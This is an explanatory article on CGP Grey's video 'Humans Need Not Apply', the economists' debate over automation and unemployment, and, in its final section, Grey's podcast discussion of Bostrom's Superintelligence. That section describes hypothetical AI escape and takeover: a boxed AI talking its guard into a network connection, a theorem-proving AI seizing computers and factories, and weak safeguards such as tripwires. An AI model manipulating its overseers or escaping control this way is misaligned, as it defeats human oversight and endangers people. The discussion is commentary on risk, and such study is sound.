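# CGP Grey's "Humans Need Not Apply" and his commentary on automation and AI

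## CGP Grey and the argument of "Humans Need Not Apply"

CGP Grey is an American educational YouTuber and podcaster who lives in the United Kingdom. He earned degrees in physics and sociology in upstate New York, later attended a master's programme in economics, and taught physics in London. Since 2010 he has run a YouTube channel, which has about seven million subscribers, on subjects such as the Electoral College, copyright law and the City of London. Most of his videos use stick-figure animation. On 13 August 2014 he released "Humans Need Not Apply", a fifteen-minute video in which he argued that machines would make many people unemployable, as engines had done to horses.

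Grey has made most of his comments about automation and artificial intelligence since then on two podcasts. He made Hello Internet with Brady Haran, who also makes educational videos, from January 2014 until May 2020. He began Cortex in June 2015 with Myke Hurley of the podcast network Relay FM, and announced a break from it after ten years. Over that time his main worry shifted from lost jobs to the danger that AI might pose to humanity.

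### "Digital Aristotle"

Grey had already applied a version of the argument to teaching, his former profession. His November 2012 video "Digital Aristotle" begins with the ordinary classroom, where a teacher's pace suits perhaps one pupil and leaves the others bored or lost. A private tutor would solve this, as Aristotle did for Alexander the Great, but there aren't enough adults to tutor every child, the cost would be enormous, and most tutors are not as good as Aristotle. Online lessons deal with the shortage and the cost but don't adapt to the pupil. According to TwinMind's *Digital Aristotle*, a machine-made summary of the video, Grey describes YouTube as a library, not a tutor. He wanted a program that would choose a lesson, test the pupil, adjust to how that pupil learns over the years, and compare results to find out which lessons work. He saw a primitive form of it in Khan Academy,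 a free website of lessons and exercises.

Grey thought schools would survive this because parents need to work and children need civilising. But he expected them to have "far fewer teachers working in them, doing far less", which he considered bad for teachers and very good for pupils.

Some teachers disagreed. In *Students Need Teacher Relationships Not Just Adaptive Software & Videos*, Fryer (2015) wrote that many children learn nothing until they trust an adult at school, and gave the example of the homeless eight- to ten-year-olds in his wife's class in Oklahoma City. He also accused Grey of believing that videos alone can teach, which is unfair, since Grey's case for the software depends on the fact that they can't. In *Technology*, Alex M., a student teacher, asked what would happen to debate clubs, drama and sports teams. Both critics were saying that explaining the curriculum is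 only part of a teacher's job, and economists later made the same point about jobs in general.

### Muscles, minds and horses

"Humans Need Not Apply" (2014) extends the reasoning to nearly everybody. Grey begins with physical tools, from ploughs to tractors, which he calls mechanical muscles. He counts these as a plain gain because almost nobody has to grow food any more, and the rest are free to specialise and grow richer. He then turns to mechanical minds, machines that can make decisions, and expects them to reduce the demand for human thinking as engines reduced the demand for strength. He calls any machine or program that does a job a person used to do a "bot".

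Grey predicts technological unemployment, in which people lose work because machines do it more cheaply, and no new work takes its place. The worry dates back to at least 1930, when John Maynard Keynes wrote that technical efficiency was rising "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption" (quoted in Mokyr and Ziebarth 2022). Keynes thought this was a temporary lag. Grey makes the much stronger claim that the economy will never find enough other uses for people.

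He defends this by imagining two horses talking in the early 1900s. One is nervous about engines. The other replies that machines have only ever made horses' lives easier, since horses no longer have to drag ploughs, carry mail across the continent or charge into battle. City work is comfortable by comparison, it says, and if the car does catch on, there will be new jobs for horses that no horse can yet imagine. The horse population peaked in 1915 and then fell. A Hacker News reader quoted the passage in 2021, in a thread collected in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply*. It includes Grey's statement that no law of economics guarantees that "better technology makes more better jobs for horses". Grey adds that people find this sentence silly, but it starts to sound right to them when "humans" replaces "horses".

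The comparison was about thirty years old by then. In a lecture at Oxford, Susskind (2020) traced it to early-1980s articles by the economist Wassily Leontief, who expected computers and robots to do to workers what cars and tractors had done to horses.

The horse analogy shows that a long run of helpful machines doesn't guarantee that the next one will help. The second horse was right that earlier machines had made life better for horses, but wrong to expect the same of the next one. The analogy can't show that people are now where horses were in 1915. When engines replaced human muscle, people could still do mental work for pay, and horses had nothing comparable. Grey therefore has to show that machines will replace mental work too, and he spends most of the video trying to do so.

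### From Baxter to the creative snowflake

Grey starts with physical work. Traditional factory robots were expensive, blind to their surroundings and built for a single task. Baxter, a two-armed robot from roboticist Rodney Brooks's company, had cameras, and workers could teach it tasks by demonstration. Grey says it cost less than an average worker's annual pay. It was slow, but he argues that this hardly matters because a robot that works at a tenth of human speed for a hundredth of the hourly cost does each piece of work for a tenth of the price. The arithmetic is right, but his hourly cost includes electricity and not the purchase price, repairs or supervision.

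Baxter impresses Grey most because it was general-purpose. Computers also began as costly custom machines, and they spread once one cheap model could do many jobs with a change of software. Grey thought Baxter was at the stage computers had reached in the 1980s. Norman (2014), in *Humans Need Not Apply*, quoted the line that sums this up: "the real change comes from last decade's stuff getting cheaper and faster". Baxter's maker, Brooks (2013), instead presented the robot in *Why we will rely on robots* as a collaborator that would take over dull tasks as the number of working-age adults fell.

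Grey turned next to transport. He proposed the name "autos" for self-driving vehicles of every kind, from warehouse carts to giant mining trucks, because he thought "car" made people think too small. He said autos already worked and only had to be better than human drivers, not perfect. He expected unions to resist and to lose. He put labour at about a third of costs at many transport companies, and argued that a firm that could save that much would find a way to do it. He then generalised with the line "So it goes with autos, so it goes for everything", which Viewpoint Vancouver's *Automation* (2014) used as its headline.

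Grey argues that office workers are a better target for automation than manual workers, because they cost more, there are more of them, and a program that replaces one needs no robot body. He concedes that even the best engineer may be unable to write a program that does your job. But with machine learning, engineers can adjust a program until it does well on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Grey calls the results bots that teach themselves, and adds that some can learn from a goal alone, without examples of how to reach it. For evidence he points to the stock market, where by his account programs make most of the trades and choose what to buy on their own, so that the floor of the New York exchange is largely a set for television. Fortune's *Bots already run the N.Y. Stock Exchange* (2014) took its headline from that passage and noted that computers were already producing financial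 news stories as well.

Grey makes a similar argument about the professions. Much of a lawyer's work takes place outside court, in drafting documents and in "discovery", the search through boxes of paper for the few pages that matter. Grey says that software already did this searching at many firms. His example in medicine is Watson, the IBM system that beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that IBM was then adapting to advise on cancer treatment. A network of medical programs could learn from what happens to every patient, not just those one doctor sees in a career. He expects the need for general doctors to shrink, though he doesn't expect doctors to disappear.

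Grey gives two replies to the viewer he addresses as a "special creative snowflake". The first is that creativity isn't magic, and he reveals that a program composed the video's background music. The second is stronger because it holds even if machines never create anything worthwhile. Very few people earn a living as artists, writers or actors, and very few ever could because those careers depend on popularity, so creative work can't take in everyone who loses a job elsewhere.

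In 2024, Grey and Hurley looked back at the video in Cortex's *Is AI Still Doom?*, and Grey explained that he put the robots and vehicles first because viewers can see them. He most wanted to reach people who work at computers and had always thought of themselves as exempt.

### The premises and the hedges

Without the examples, the argument comes to this:

- Technology gets better, cheaper and faster at a rate that biology can't match.
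- Businesses adopt whatever is cheaper, and workers who resist lose. In Grey's phrase, "economics always wins".
- Machines can now take over mental work as well as physical work, including skilled work.
- New kinds of job employ too few people to make up the difference.
- So a large number of capable people will become unemployable, through no fault of their own.

Bloggers who shared the video tended to shorten the list. Kottke.org's *Humans need not apply* reduced it to the speed of technology and the power of economics, which together make automation inevitable. That is a fair account of why automation happens, but it doesn't show that unemployment will follow, because a society could automate every job it now has and still find other things for people to do. To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the claim about new jobs, which Grey covers in about a minute near the end.

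Grey qualifies his prediction. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes the passage in which he says machines will push people out "not immediately, not everywhere, but in large enough numbers and soon enough" to cause a huge problem for a society that hasn't prepared. He gives no date. He also says that he isn't calling automation bad, only inevitable, and describes it as a way to produce abundance with little effort. These qualifications are easy to miss because he says that the jobs in transport "are over" in the same level voice he uses for everything else. Grey acknowledged this difficulty on Cortex, where he said that a narrator can't keep signalling how confident he is in each claim without becoming tedious to listen to.

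Grey also offers no remedy. He ends by asking people to start thinking about what to do, and within days viewers were suggesting universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Miessler (2014), in *The Coming Future of Unemployable Humans*, told readers to watch the video alongside two articles on the idea. Fernhout, in *Humans Need Not Apply*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, reported that people on Reddit were also suggesting it.

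### Where the numbers come from

The best-known figure from the video is 45 percent, which people often repeat as the share of jobs that machines could take. Grey shows a list of American jobs ranked by how many people do them, with transport at the top, and remarks that nearly all of them existed in some form a hundred years ago. As Barker pointed out in *Humans Need Not Apply*, the first new one is computer programmer, at number 33. The 45 percent is the share of the workforce in the 32 jobs above it, so it measures how many people work in large, old occupations. Grey makes his own judgement that almost all of these are targets for automation, and he doesn't estimate the odds for each job.

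Grey's figure was a headcount, but it is easily confused with a figure for jobs at risk that circulated the same year. Slate's notice of the video, which Futurist Gerd reposted, opened with an estimate from the *Economist* that 47 percent of jobs were at risk of automation within two decades.

Grey compares the 45 percent figure with the 25 percent unemployment of the Great Depression, the usual estimate for the United States at its worst point in 1933. He forecasts that technology that already worked in 2014 could push unemployment past 25 percent "pretty soon". That would still be a catastrophe, though it is well below 45 percent.

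Grey also uses the same list as evidence that new jobs won't rescue displaced workers, though it is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that brand-new occupations employ few people, but displaced workers can also move into older occupations that are growing, as the descendants of farm workers moved into shops, schools and hospitals. A ranking from a single year doesn't show which occupations are growing.

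Grey puts the number of transport jobs at about 3 million in the United States and, "extrapolating", around 70 million worldwide. He doesn't explain how he extrapolated, but scaling by population gives nearly the same number. The world had about 23 times as many people as the United States in 2014, which would mean 69 million jobs. This method assumes that every country employs drivers at the American rate, so the 70 million is only a guess at the scale. The American figure is, if anything, low. Andrew McAfee of MIT, in an earlier TED talk transcribed in Amara's *Are droids taking our jobs?*, put truck drivers alone at about 3.5 million.

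### Making, reception and influence

Grey paid for the video through Subbable, a crowdfunding site, and made it by himself. He used stock footage instead of his usual animation, mainly because fifteen minutes was too long for him to animate alone. He told Hurley that most of his videos start from private curiosity, but that this was a rare one made to influence a public conversation. He felt that too few people were discussing the possibility that automation would be different this time.

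The video passed a million views within days, reached 1.5 million by 17 August according to Fortune, and had more than 18 million by June 2026. Business Insider, the Huffington Post and Forbes covered it, mostly with praise, and the Verge thought the ending was perhaps too pessimistic but the thesis was sound. Technology blogger John Gruber called it "fascinating and persuasive" in Daring Fireball's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014). Readers were less united, and Vice's *Why Automation Today Is Like Computers in the 1980s* reported that Reddit users were split on the day of release. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Luddite Horses and Why Your Job May Soon Cease to Exist* (2014), a post about the video on a blog for academic publishers, one reader doubted that people who want bigger cars and longer holidays would ever settle for less work.

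Grey has since changed the video's title several times to emphasize its comparison of humans to horses. It was "Automation: How Humans Became Horses" in October 2025, "Humans Are Becoming Horses" by January 2026, and later "What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us".

The video's influence is harder to establish than its viewership. It did reach teachers. AI4K12's *Humans Need Not Apply*, an entry in a collection of resources for teaching AI in schools, recommends it for middle school and up, but the listing doesn't show how many classes watched it. Hacker News users were still citing the video and arguing about its horse analogy in 2022. The remaining evidence is personal testimony. Grey said in 2024 that people he meets at conferences bring up this video surprisingly often, always because it first introduced them to technological unemployment or first made them take it seriously. There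 is no reason to doubt him, but people who approach him at conferences are not a random sample of the audience for a video with 18 million views.

Hurley remembered watching the video in 2014 and telling a friend that it was very good but that the machines would never take his own job. Looking back, he called that denial. Grey was delighted and told Hurley he was exactly the person the snowflake line was for.

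## Economists' objections and the record since 2014

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, responded to the video three days after its release. In Digitopoly's *The ownership of the machines* (2014), he praised Grey's clarity and accepted that routine jobs were vulnerable, but argued that the horse comparison misleads people about what happens next. A writer at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, had shared the "rather terrifying" video that week and then passed on Gans's critique. Single Lunch's *The economic effects of automation aren't what you think they are* (2019), written as the automation FAQ for Reddit's r/economics forum, is harsher, naming Grey and calling his argument "wrong and uninformed".

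Most other economists who have written about the comparison between people and horses were not responding to Grey, and one or two of them argue for his position better than he did.

### Owners, voters and customers

Gans points out that horses were capital in the economist's sense, like the engines that replaced them, rather than labour, and the losers were people who had invested in horses. A displaced worker, unlike a displaced horse, is also a customer. Suppose robots can make a pair of shoes for $10 and a jobless man values them at $50. Gans thinks capitalism is too good at finding opportunities to let that $40 of value go to waste. The man has no income, so Gans expects government to give him some, because businesses want the sale to happen too.

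Readers of Digitopoly objected that a man with no money can't pay $50 for anything, however much he wants it. They added that businesses as a group might gain from giving the unemployed money to spend, but each business would gain more by leaving the others to pay. A government can solve that by taxing all of them, so the argument depends on politics. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT were willing to rely on politics. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), they argued that people have defences horses lacked. Afflictor's *It’s Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies* lists political will and revolution among them.

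All this contradicts Grey less than it seems to, and he and Gans could both be right. Gans accepts that there may be unemployment and denies only that the unemployed will become "horse meat". Grey predicted that people would be unable to find work and said society hadn't prepared for it.

Gans also asks why workers shouldn't own the robots. He argues that a worker would outbid a business for one, because the worker gets nothing without it, while the business could always hire someone who has one. But suppose a robot earns $100 a day whoever owns it, and a business that hires a worker with a robot keeps $40 and pays $60. Owning the robot is then worth an extra $60 a day to either side, so neither has a reason to bid more, and the winner is probably whoever has the cash. Gans's example is the washing machine, which usually belonged to the person who had done the washing. A reader replied that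 homes and businesses bought such machines to avoid employing anyone. Another said that poor people could lease a robot or buy it in instalments, which is true if lenders trust them to keep earning.

Gans also thought that a robot would have to do better work than a person to take skilled jobs. A reader whose company sold financial courses to bankrupt people disagreed, arguing that if a lawyer charges $1,500 for a bankruptcy and a program does a slightly worse job for $50, most clients will take the program.

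Universal basic income is the obvious way to get money to people without work, but Grey has mostly left others to discuss it. Neither he nor Hurley brought it up in the ninety-minute anniversary episode of Cortex, released on 23 August 2024. Single Lunch doesn't much object to a basic income but considers it a solution to the wrong problem. A basic income doesn't retrain anybody, and a government can design one to pay out exactly what an ordinary welfare system does. The FAQ instead recommends the economist Jason Furman's 2016 proposals, which include more flexible education and serious help for people changing jobs. That is good advice if there are jobs to change to, which Grey disputes.

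### Tasks, jobs and the 45 percent

The more damaging objection is that a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them. Single Lunch gives the example of a radiologist, who would still have at least 28 other tasks if software read all the X-rays.

The effect on radiologists then depends on demand for scans. Suppose a region has a hundred radiologists and software halves the time each scan takes. Fifty could now do the old workload. If cheaper, faster scans lead doctors to order twice as many, all hundred stay busy. If doctors order no more than before, half the radiologists have to find other work, or all of them stay and earn less.

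So even if Grey is right that nearly all those occupations are targets, it does not follow that automating 45 percent of jobs would mean 45 percent unemployment. The same caution applies to newer figures. *You are not a horse*, by economist Brian Albrecht (2026), cites an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers. That does not mean 80 percent of American workers will lose their jobs.

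Automation replaces labour by design, but David Autor of MIT argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that it also makes the remaining work more productive and raises output, which increases the demand for workers. His best-known example is the bank teller. In a talk of the same title for a general audience, he said that the United States had about 250,000 tellers in 1970 and about twice as many some 45 years later, despite the cash machine. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

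The number of tellers has since fallen as customers moved to banking by phone, which makes them a less comforting example. Albrecht describes a similar pattern that James Bessen, the economist who collected the teller figures, found in the textile industry. Power looms reduced the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, cloth became cheap, and people bought so much more of it that mill employment rose for decades. Eventually people had enough cloth, and further automation eliminated jobs. A long rise in employment can therefore be followed by a collapse, which is roughly what the worried horse in Grey's video feared.

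Defenders of the task argument reply that people can do something else. Single Lunch counts three things horses did for the economy (hauling loads, carrying people and recreation) against some 20,000 tasks that people do. Horton argues that the horse's problem was extreme specialisation, not low skill. Horses supplied only force, whereas even low-paid jobs now tend to mix physical, intellectual and emotional work. This is a real weakness in the analogy, because farm workers' descendants, unlike horses, had other jobs to go to when machines took over most farm work.

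Brad DeLong of Berkeley gives the best reply to the usual reassurance that machines lower prices, customers spend the savings on something else, and that spending creates new work. DeLong (2015), in *What would “peak human” look like?*, observed that an economist could have said the same about horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. Soon after the engine arrived, an additional horse was worth less than its feed.

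DeLong also explains why people escaped. Every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed a human brain to control it, so each new machine created mental work while reducing the need for human strength and dexterity. Machines that control themselves break that pattern. This explanation gives a reason for Grey's distinction between mechanical muscles and mechanical minds.

The task argument also depends on there being plenty of tasks that machines can't do, and past examples of such tasks have held up poorly. In 2019 Single Lunch listed "conducting original research" as something nobody could encode in a machine. By July 2026 economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, was telling philosophers at Google DeepMind that AI would beat them at proofs. He described a job advertisement for one person who, with AI agents, would do the work of a whole think tank,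 and thought this was probably possible already. Cowen still doesn't expect mass unemployment, because he thinks many jobs will go on requiring people due to comparative advantage.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each gives up less than the other by doing certain tasks. David Ricardo worked it out for countries two centuries ago. In an example published by Econlib, James Miller applies it to robots in a world with only wine and cake, where people can always profitably make at least one of the two. They can make wine if robots produce so much cake that one bottle buys a thousand cakes, or bake if robots produce vast amounts of wine.

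Take a machine and a worker who can each write reports or cook meals:

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but the worker gives up fewer reports to cook a meal. Suppose he trades his meals to the machine's owner for three reports each. An hour of cooking now gets him three reports instead of the one he could have written. The owner gives three reports for a meal instead of giving up five to have the machine cook it. Both are better off, however fast the machine is, as long as the figures in the last column differ.

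If the machine costs $40 an hour to run, it cooks a meal for $2, so nobody will pay the worker more than $2 for one of his. He cooks one meal an hour, so his wage can't exceed $2 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to $4 an hour, his maximum wage falls to 20 cents. He still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still gains from trade, because nothing in the table has changed.

His 20 cents will buy a meal, because meals have become cheap as well. But he will struggle to pay for anything the machine doesn't make cheaper, such as housing. If his rent is $10 a day, he used to earn it in five hours and now needs fifty.

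Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that workers will earn enough to live on. Dorf on Law's *Will Technology Make Workers Obsolete or Merely More Miserable?* (2022) notes that a less productive country is better off trading than not trading but can still be very poor. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay defending the optimistic view, replied that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to live on. Horses had the same problem because they needed pasture and feed that their owners could put to better use. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument: the theory doesn't imply that people would make better use of a given amount of sunlight than a far more capable machine. The number of horses in Europe has fallen by 90 percent since 1890, according to a comment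 on *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

The outcome then depends on whether an hour of machine time stays expensive. Martin Ford, in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines*, argued that it won't, because owners can copy machines on demand and nobody can copy a person. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that it will, because transistors can only shrink so far. Their gates now sit about 48 nanometres apart and can't shrink below the width of a carbon atom, about 0.34 nanometres, which leaves room for roughly a 140-fold gain in density. The essay also says the cost of computing had already fallen by more than that in two years. But chips didn't become 140 times denser in those two years, so most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, and a limit on density won't necessarily stop it. A better argument is that limited energy and land will keep machine time expensive, though people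 need energy and land too.

Albrecht tries to calculate a minimum for labour's share of income. He defines the horse outcome as a world in which no spending pays for human work at any point in the supply chain. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and the other 15 percent consists of services such as elder care, surgery and live performance, where at least 30 percent of the price pays for human work. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending.

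That is correct, but staying above zero still allows a very large fall. Even the number of horses did not fall to zero. By Albrecht's own figures, American farms still had about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, compared with a national peak of 27.3 million horses in 1920. If workers receive about 60 percent of income today, the economy would have to grow thirteenfold before a 4.5 percent share matched their present pay.

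His argument about how people spend the money they save on cheaper goods is stronger. As goods became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending to services, which pay more of each dollar to workers. He cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Richer people seem to want more human attention. Philip Trammell, whose objection Albrecht takes seriously, doubts that this will last when AI can keep inventing rivals to every human service. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market, but its share fell below a fifth as alternatives multiplied, even though plenty of people still liked it.

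### Self-driving cars

Grey's most confident predictions in 2014 were about transport. He said in the video that self-driving cars "just need to be better than us", and that human drivers killed 40,000 people a year in the United States alone. In "The Simple Solution to Traffic" (2016), he explained that one driver's braking can start a jam because everyone behind reacts a little late. Drivers could prevent this by staying midway between the cars in front and behind, but they don't. His real solution was therefore to let computers drive, since self-driving cars could all pull away together and cross junctions without traffic lights.

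Grey had expected that by 2024 he would be able to order a self-driving car as casually as a taxi. He spent much of that year around Phoenix, where Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, already offered such rides. On Cortex he said the cars were all over the city, mostly carrying what looked like families of tourists filming the empty driver's seat. He found them so unremarkable that he never got round to taking one. But they operated in hardly any cities besides Phoenix and San Francisco, and he called his old timeline "totally wrong". He had also become less confident that all cars would ever drive themselves, because public resistance seemed to grow as the technology got closer.

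Grey called the line about self-driving cars being better than human drivers "the wrongest thing I've said in the video". He had decided that people want the cars to be perfect, not just better than human drivers, because they want control. In his view, people would rather run a higher risk of dying through their own mistake than a lower risk of dying through someone else's, which is also why flying frightens them.

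Hurley disagreed about both cars and planes. He thought people demand safe planes because a plane crash is so much worse than a car crash. With cars, they want someone to blame. They can accept that a driver did what a person could in the moment, but they assume a computer could have chosen differently and that somebody programmed it not to. He admitted that self-driving cars made him uneasy and that he couldn't say why.

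Hurley's explanation fits driverless taxis better. Passengers in an ordinary taxi have no control either, and few of them mind, but they have a driver to hold responsible. If Hurley is right, clear rules about who pays after a crash might reduce the resistance, whereas no rule could give passengers control.

The evidence since then supports Grey's view of the cars better than it supports his timetable. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found about 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. By that comparison, which is the company's own, the cars had passed Grey's original test of being better than human drivers. Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week by April 2025, so many people were evidently willing to accept cars that weren't perfect. But its fleet had only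 about 1,500 cars, which can't have replaced many of the roughly 3 million American transport jobs that Grey had said "are over".

He was more impressed in 2024, after using a test version of Tesla's self-driving system in North Carolina. He said Tesla had replaced its engineers' handwritten rules with a neural network trained on many hours of video of people driving. Earlier versions had driven competently but oddly, but this one merged and handled stop signs so much like a person that he called it "spooky". He expected the same change to reach other machines.

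### Warehouses, offices and pay

Grey counted the small self-driving carts in warehouses as a success. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but it still employed about 1.5 million people, so the robots had not emptied its warehouses of workers. Two of his other examples did badly. Baxter's manufacturer closed in 2018, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Grey's broader idea that people would carry a doctor on their phones has held up better, and in 2024 he was consulting a language model about medical matters himself.

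The video has aged best on office work. In studies Albrecht cites, customer-support staff using AI resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, people doing professional writing tasks with it finished in 40 percent less time with better results, and programmers using it completed a test task 55.8 percent faster. But these studies measured tasks, and the effect on jobs is less clear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 17.9 percent more software developers in 2034 than in 2024, and 5.2 million more jobs overall. Albrecht concedes that the projections could be badly wrong.

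In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported, from payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. This looks like an early form of what Grey described, though employers were also cutting back after a hiring boom, which makes the cause harder to isolate. Cowen also expects losses among the well-educated professionals who prosper in law, finance and consulting by following the rules. He thinks perhaps two-thirds of them could lose that position within 20 to 25 years, but he expects them to end up in less glamorous jobs rather than out of work.

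Workers' total pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If their share drops from 60 to 55 percent while the economy grows by a fifth, their total pay rises by a tenth. Albrecht thinks the United States may be in that position now. He also finds that the industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. This is evidence against the view that software always displaces workers, although most of the software was built to help office workers rather than replace them.

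Grey's boldest forecast, that existing technology could push unemployment above 25 percent "pretty soon", has not come true. The highest monthly unemployment rate in the United States since 2014 was just under 15 percent, in April 2020, and the pandemic caused it.

On Cortex, Grey said that physical automation had come much more slowly than he expected. Software progress had also disappointed him for years, until it became "terrifyingly fast" in the previous two. He still thought the video held up well, especially its second half, where he turns to office work. In 2014 he had predicted the future by imagining more of the present, and he said he wouldn't dare do that for the next ten years.

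Grey still held that whatever is cheaper and faster wins, but added that it takes longer than one thinks. Replacement is only beginning when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Hurley suggested that companies might hold back because the public wouldn't accept mass replacement. Grey thought the reason was closer to inertia. Organisations don't change arrangements that work, and new organisations built without the old parts gradually replace them. Cowen makes a similar point about electricity, which the United States took forty years to distribute well, though he expects AI to spread faster.

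The amendment makes the rule more believable but much harder to test. Readers could have checked Grey's 2014 forecast against unemployment figures within a decade or so. Without a date, a job that survives may be safe or may still be automated later.

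## Superintelligence, AlphaGo and how machines learn

By late 2015 Grey worried that a machine much cleverer than people could end up killing all of them, a larger worry than lost jobs. He explained this to Brady Haran in "20,000 Years of Torment", episode 52 of Hello Internet, where the two spent almost an hour on *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

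Grey said the book had changed his mind somewhat against his will. For most of his life he had expected technology to bring "nothing but sunshine and rainbows". He loved the *Terminator* films but thought it silly to take them seriously. He assumed that if people ever built intelligent machines, they would either merge with them or design them to help. After reading the book, he classed AI with asteroid strikes as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. He disliked this opinion but kept returning to it.

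Bostrom's way of arguing persuaded Grey. He remembered Bostrom stating his assumptions and following them to their conclusions without using metaphors, and he was embarrassed that he had never done this himself. The book does contain metaphors, however. It opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl to help around the nest before they know how to tame one. Grey apologised for needing a metaphor of his own, in which gorillas create humans and end up in zoos, but Bostrom makes much the same comparison in his preface. A later chapter compares workers with horses, as Grey did in "Humans Need Not Apply", which he released a few weeks after the book came out.

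### Why someone might build it

Grey meant a general intelligence, one that could go beyond its instructions and surprise its makers as a child surprises its parents. He spent little time on whether this is possible, because Bostrom devotes the first part of his book to it. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who thinks Bostrom is wrong, gave a fair summary of the case in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb. Minds exist, and if brains are ordinary matter, engineers could in principle copy one in electronics. Physics doesn't limit intelligence to the human level, just as it doesn't limit speed to the cheetah's; a motorcycle is faster, although no animal could evolve into one. Computers can still get much faster, and a mind that ran on one would work at electronic speed. Whatever its goals, it would pursue them better if it were cleverer, so it would have a reason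 to improve itself repeatedly.

Grey's own example was a simulation of a human brain, neuron by neuron. Haran asked whose brain the researchers would copy, and at what instant, since neural connections differ between people and change from second to second. Grey didn't know. He vaguely remembered a simulated rat brain that ran at a hundredth of normal speed, but warned listeners that he might have the details wrong. The best-known work of that year, by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, simulated only about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a whole rat brain has around 200 million.

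Haran thought people could avoid the danger only by not making such a machine, but he didn't expect them to hold back. He called it the Mount Everest of computers. Grey agreed that if it can be done, somebody will do it, and most of his pessimism rests on this. Yet in the same conversation he praised the way governments handle smallpox, which a few laboratories keep under strict conditions. He suggested that AI research might need similar rules because it could be closer to a bioweapon than to ordinary technology, a comparison he was still making in 2024. The handling of smallpox suggests that people can sometimes agree to leave a dangerous thing alone, but a program is harder to lock up because anyone can copy it.

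### Haran and the machine in the box

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of getting useful work out of such a machine without letting it do great harm. Grey said Elon Musk took the problem seriously enough to give about ten million dollars towards research.

Haran wondered why a clever computer would want anything, since the desire of powerful people to conquer countries is a human trait. Grey answered that germs behave as if they want to reproduce and consume resources, though they have no thoughts. Haran then gave his own example, in which someone tells an all-powerful computer to put a flag on the moon whatever it takes, and it turns everyone into rocket fuel. In Grey's version, a computer told to prove a theorem takes over other computers to speed up the work, then factories to make more of them, until no people are left. Haran admitted to some affection for a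 machine that was only trying to finish its maths problem, but he accepted that what looks like a desire may only be an instruction.

Haran was harder to persuade about containment. Grey asked him to imagine sitting at a computer that held an artificial intelligence and had no internet connection. The machine could talk to him, and only he could stop it from getting out. Grey asked whether he could keep it disconnected forever. Haran thought he could, and asked why anyone would make a connection possible. Grey replied that everyone he asked was equally confident, but he thought they would all fail, himself included. People would talk to the machine only because it was useful, so it would always have something to offer. In their example, it promises to cure cancer in exchange for ten minutes with Wikipedia. Grey compared guarding it to gorillas building a cage for a human.

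Haran said that plenty of people were cleverer than he was, but they couldn't make him do whatever they liked. He conceded that a machine as far above him as a god might manage it, but said that being smarter wasn't enough by itself. This is a good objection, and Cegłowski made a similar one in his talk, saying that Stephen Hawking could study feline psychology for his whole career and still not talk his cat into its carrier.

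Grey had two answers. The first was that a machine that can improve itself might quickly go from not very clever to a thousand times cleverer than anyone, a gap that would make the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one look tiny. This depends on a speed of improvement that he asserted but didn't defend. The second was that the guard has to win every time and the machine only once. This is a better answer because it works even if the machine is only a little cleverer than the guard. If the guard has a one in a thousand chance of giving in each day, the chance that he holds out for three years is 0.999^1,095, or about 33 percent. The cat is also a poor model for the guard, since it wants nothing that Hawking could give it by talking.

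Haran asked whether people could just turn off the internet, or all the electricity. Grey guessed that a month without power would kill at least a billion people. He added that a guide on a tour of the Hoover Dam had told him its automatic systems keep producing electricity and make the dam surprisingly hard to shut down. Both answers concern a machine that has already spread around the world, and they don't show that its makers couldn't switch it off while it was still on one computer in one building, if they noticed in time that they should.

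Grey called the available safeguards "pitiful". One is to use the machine as an oracle that can only answer questions. Another is a tripwire, which wipes the program as soon as it tries to reach the network. He thought the best that people might ever manage was a series of half-formed AIs, each useful for a short time before it set off its tripwire. Even this would have to work perfectly every time. And if one team restrained its machine, another team's unrestrained machine might overtake it.

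He also didn't expect better instructions to help much. People find it very hard to say exactly what they want, and they disagree with each other, so much would depend on which team succeeded first. When Haran brought up Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, they agreed that Asimov had written the laws to fail, because his stories are about those failures.

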